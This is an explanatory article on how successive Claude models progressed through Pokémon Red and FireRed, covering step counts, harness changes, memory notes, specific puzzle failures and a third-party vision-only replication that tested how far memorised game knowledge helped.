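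## How later Claude models finished the game

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was the first Claude model to get beyond Celadon City. At first, it did no better than its predecessors at the fourth gym. It circled the building for about four days and 8,000 steps, and tried to cut through the roof because it remembered that Cut had something to do with getting in. It then gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, where it found the lift key that every earlier model had missed. When it returned to the gym more than 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately spotted the tree it needed to cut.

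By then, Hershey had made the hideout slightly easier by having the harness mark the arrow tiles as obstacles and wait for the character to stop sliding before taking a screenshot. Opus 4.5 still lost about 9,000 steps because it overlooked two arrows beside its character. They were the only way forward, but they pointed left, and Claude was heading for the lift, which was somewhere to the right.

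### Eight badges and 230,000 steps

Opus 4.5 went on to win all eight badges. By early 2026 it had used about 230,000 steps and was stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. Two buildings accounted for 70% of the total:

| Part of the game | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 |
| Silph Co. | 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |
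| Everything else, including Victory Road so far | 31,000 |

Silph Co. is an office tower full of locked doors, and the Card Key that opens them lies on the floor of an out-of-the-way room. Opus 4.5 treated objects on the ground as worthless. It often missed them even though the harness labelled them, and when it did notice the key, it tended to mistake it for a bystander. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the key for no apparent reason. In the Cinnabar Mansion, switches open and close barriers. Claude could not work out how the switches and barriers were connected, and it recorded its wrong guesses in its notes.

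Opus 4.5 therefore won its eight badges in large part through persistence. Viewers repeatedly declared the run hopeless, and a person in the same position would probably have stopped playing. But the run also contains better evidence of coherence than anything Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 had walked past an item that the player has to trade for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. When it discovered much later that it needed Strength, it followed its notes back to the spot and quickly got the item.

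### Opus 4.6 and its notes

Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 on the stream in early 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly a seventh as many as Opus 4.5 had needed. Most of the reduction came from the two buildings. A single false belief about objects on the floor accounted for most of the 50,000 steps Opus 4.5 took in Silph Co. One run of each model isn't enough to tell how often either would form such a belief.

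Anthropic credits better note-taking for some of the progress. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for programmers that acknowledges discussions with Hershey, compares the memory files of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the game's second town. It had written down what characters told it, important or not, and two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and only 10 files, sorted into directories. One file collected lessons from its failures, such as how many items the bag can hold and the exact position of a wall it had found to be solid.

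Opus 4.6 had won its third badge by its 14,000th step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 steps to do so on the 2025 chart, so Opus 4.6 was at least two and a half times as fast. This ratio is rough, because Opus 4.6 may have won the badge well before that step, and 3.7 had only two badges after 35,000 steps in one of its public runs. The difference also doesn't reflect only a year of progress, since Hershey had changed the harness in between and Opus is a larger type of model than Sonnet.

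The number of files also doesn't measure performance, and better vision alone could have taken Opus 4.6 further. Anthropic gives stronger evidence from BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find. Each model had to summarise its earlier work as its context window filled up. With the same set-up, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The test doesn't involve pixel art, so the newer models probably did get better at deciding what to keep, although they may also have become better at searching.

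### The switch that two models could not find

Victory Road contains a series of puzzles in which the player opens a barrier by pushing a boulder onto a switch, a floor tile with a round mark on it. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck here. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles have many more tiles to try. After a while it began to doubt that there was a switch, and it stayed in the cave for months.

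Many viewers concluded that the models could not see the switch. If so, the failure provides little evidence about their planning, and it fits Hershey's threshold argument that one weak skill can keep a model from completing a whole task.

Another regular viewer, who had read Opus 4.6's reasoning during the puzzles, disagreed. The model often noticed that the tile looked different and sometimes suggested it might be a switch. But it then mistook the tile for decoration, or for an item it had little interest in, and went back to pushing boulders at random. Claude rarely thought to look for the target before moving the boulder. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

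That episode suggests that Opus 4.6 could see the tile well enough to use a description of it, but did not habitually look for the odd tile, and that it then lost the description because it judged poorly what to keep. Both are failures of coherence in Hershey's sense. Poor vision probably mattered too, because a blurry impression is easier to dismiss. Running Opus 4.6 again with one sentence about the switch in its prompt would show how much of the problem was recognition.

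### Opus 4.7 wins

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) listed sharper vision, better coding and an ability to check its own work among the model's improvements. In May, Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish *Pokémon Red*.

The model could see the switches in Victory Road, but it still reasoned about them slowly. In one puzzle, it knew from its notes and a stored screenshot that the switch was on the left, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It did better in the final battles. After narrowly losing to the hero's rival, it bought medicine for its team, tried again and won.

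Viewers also noticed that Opus 4.7 gave up on a failing approach sooner. This helped in puzzles, where it tried something else, but it also made the model leave places it could have finished. When it had trouble in the dark Rock Tunnel, for example, it left to get Flash. Human players need Flash to light the cave, but Claude's harness already highlights the squares where the character can walk, so Flash didn't help.

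Luck may have helped as well. Earlier models had used Dig, a move that carries the player out of a cave, to leave half-solved puzzles and start again. Opus 4.7 found Dig when no Pokémon on its team could learn it, and later threw it away to make room in its bag. One viewer considered this important. Another pointed out that Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved several of them more than once, so Dig would probably have slowed it down without ending the run.

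There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon, though some people wondered about this after the publicity. A company that wanted to beat the game by training on it would probably not have waited more than a year, and Opus 4.7 was a gradual improvement on its predecessors and shared many of their weaknesses.

### What Hershey changed for the winning run

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 some new abilities. He had also removed several kinds of help over the preceding months:

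- **Added:** a tool for zooming in on part of the screen, a tool for storing screenshots or pieces of them, and permission to press more buttons in one step.
- **Removed:** the second copy of Claude that acted as a critic, hints for interpreting the picture, much of the general advice in the prompt, and limits on the memory files.

The zoom tool and stored screenshots each helped Opus 4.7, but neither seems to have decided the outcome of its run. It needed to zoom in to read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout, but it recognised the switches in Victory Road without zooming. The screenshots helped in Cerulean City, where it walked past the Pokémon Center because the building had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later Pokémon games. After finding the real shop, it looked at its saved screenshot and worked out its mistake.

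The longer button sequences matter more when comparing step counts. Hershey had restricted repeated presses to prevent mistakes. A conversation that needs ten presses of the A button could take ten steps under the old rule and one under the new one, even if the model plays no better. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. The change also left more room in the context window, since random battles in Victory Road no longer filled it with as many screenshots. But an older model with the same freedom might have made more mistakes. Counting button presses as well as steps would partly fix the comparison.

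Removing the critic makes the win more impressive, because Opus 4.7 had to notice its own loops.

Hershey has said little about these runs. According to iPhone in Canada, he told the Wall Street Journal in January 2026, while Opus 4.5 was still playing, that much of the progress also came from better harnesses, including memory systems that help a model remember important details. A news digest, *Anthropic updates Claude’s founding document*, adds that he applies what he learns from the game directly to customers' projects. He appears to have made no public comment on how Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 played, so the interpretations of those runs come from other people.

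### Hershey's forecasts

In early 2025, Hershey told The Information that he did not expect Claude 3.7 Sonnet to finish the game. The model never earned more than three badges.

He also expected the model to struggle badly in the Safari Zone, a park that limits how far the player can walk on each visit, because Claude was poor at finding efficient routes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got there. Opus 4.5 needed about 8,000 steps, eight times as many as in Mt. Moon but far fewer than in Silph Co. or the Cinnabar Mansion. It got through by searching the park systematically and keeping good notes, without needing to become especially good at planning routes. Hershey was right that the park would be difficult, but he did not foresee that the model would be held up longest in places where it had to question a belief or connect a cause with a distant effect.

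His forecast about the measure itself is harder to judge. He worried that a small improvement might end the test's usefulness, but he told Engadget that he might not yet understand everything that would make the next model good, in which case he would keep learning from the test. For a year small improvements were not enough. The next four models got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 did get further, but it ran into new trouble in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. A short commentary, *on getting unstuck*, likewise attributes the win to steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, with some help from the tools. In the last stage, however, a small improvement was enough. Opus 4.7 was only modestly better than Opus 4.6, but it finished the game, whereas Opus 4.6 spent months in the last cave.

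### *FireRed* from screenshots alone

Anthropic soon used a harder version of the test. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Pokémon Red* with more detailed graphics. Fable 5 received only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or facts from the game's memory. Anthropic described the software that earlier models had needed as a "complex helper harness", although Hershey had called the facts it supplied "pretty minor".

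In the announcement, Anthropic cited the result as evidence of better vision, whereas it had cited the 2025 badges as evidence of focus. To show that Fable 5 had a better memory, Anthropic used a different game, *Slay the Spire*, in which players build a deck of cards as they fight their way up a tower. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance in that game three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

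Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so the blogger qingze built a similar harness and had Fable 5 play the first part of the game (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, 2026). In each turn, Fable 5 saw one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it replaced its history with a summary. The game was a Chinese fan translation, which made the text harder to read. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and qingze stopped the run at 2,000 turns.

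This confirms that the model can play from screenshots alone. It is weaker evidence for qingze's conclusion that finishing the game is only a matter of budget, because several Claude models won early badges and then stalled for months. The likely cost of a full game is also uncertain. By qingze's later estimate, the run covered about 10% of the story, so a full game would take about 20,000 turns and cost about $735. But the run advanced the game's clock by only 19 minutes, and at that rate a 25-hour game would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800.

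### What Claude already knew

Fable 5's success may have depended partly on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games, although the prompt told it not to rely on this. qingze found examples in the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and that it would then have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The parcel did not come up in the game until 141 turns later. The model also later recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he used.

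To find out how much this knowledge was worth, qingze ran the same model and harness on a fan-made game released in January 2026, for which Fable 5 was unlikely to have read a guide. qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compares the two runs:

| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Progress | First badge and part of the next road | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
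| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

Memorised knowledge does not explain the whole difference, because the second game also starts in a difficult maze, as qingze acknowledges. But familiarity with a game can hide the weakness that Hershey wants to measure. At turn 456 in the second game, Fable 5 stood in front of what it recognised as a probable Pokémon Center and walked on. More than a thousand turns later, somebody sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island, and it could not find the building again. In *FireRed*, a model can make up for a lapse like this by remembering where things are from a guide.

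It also makes the score a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work. A customer's internal software usually has no published walkthrough, so an agent exploring it is in a position more like Fable 5's in the fan-made game.

Memorisation is less of a problem when comparing Claude models with each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already knew the gym leaders and much of the plot, but it won only three badges. Opus 4.5 knew that Cut was involved and still attacked the gym's roof. No Claude model seems to have memorised the solutions to individual puzzles, so the later models had to solve them by playing.

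The comparison is less reliable only if newer models remember more of the game than older ones did. Some do, since later Claude models knew about the tree that hides the way out of Cerulean City. Larger models also tend to recall details more precisely, and Hershey's best results came first from Sonnet and later from the larger Opus. To measure the effect, qingze proposes quizzing different models on obscure facts about *FireRed*, then having Fable 5 play a version with the same graphics but a rearranged map, where it would go the wrong way if it relied on memory.
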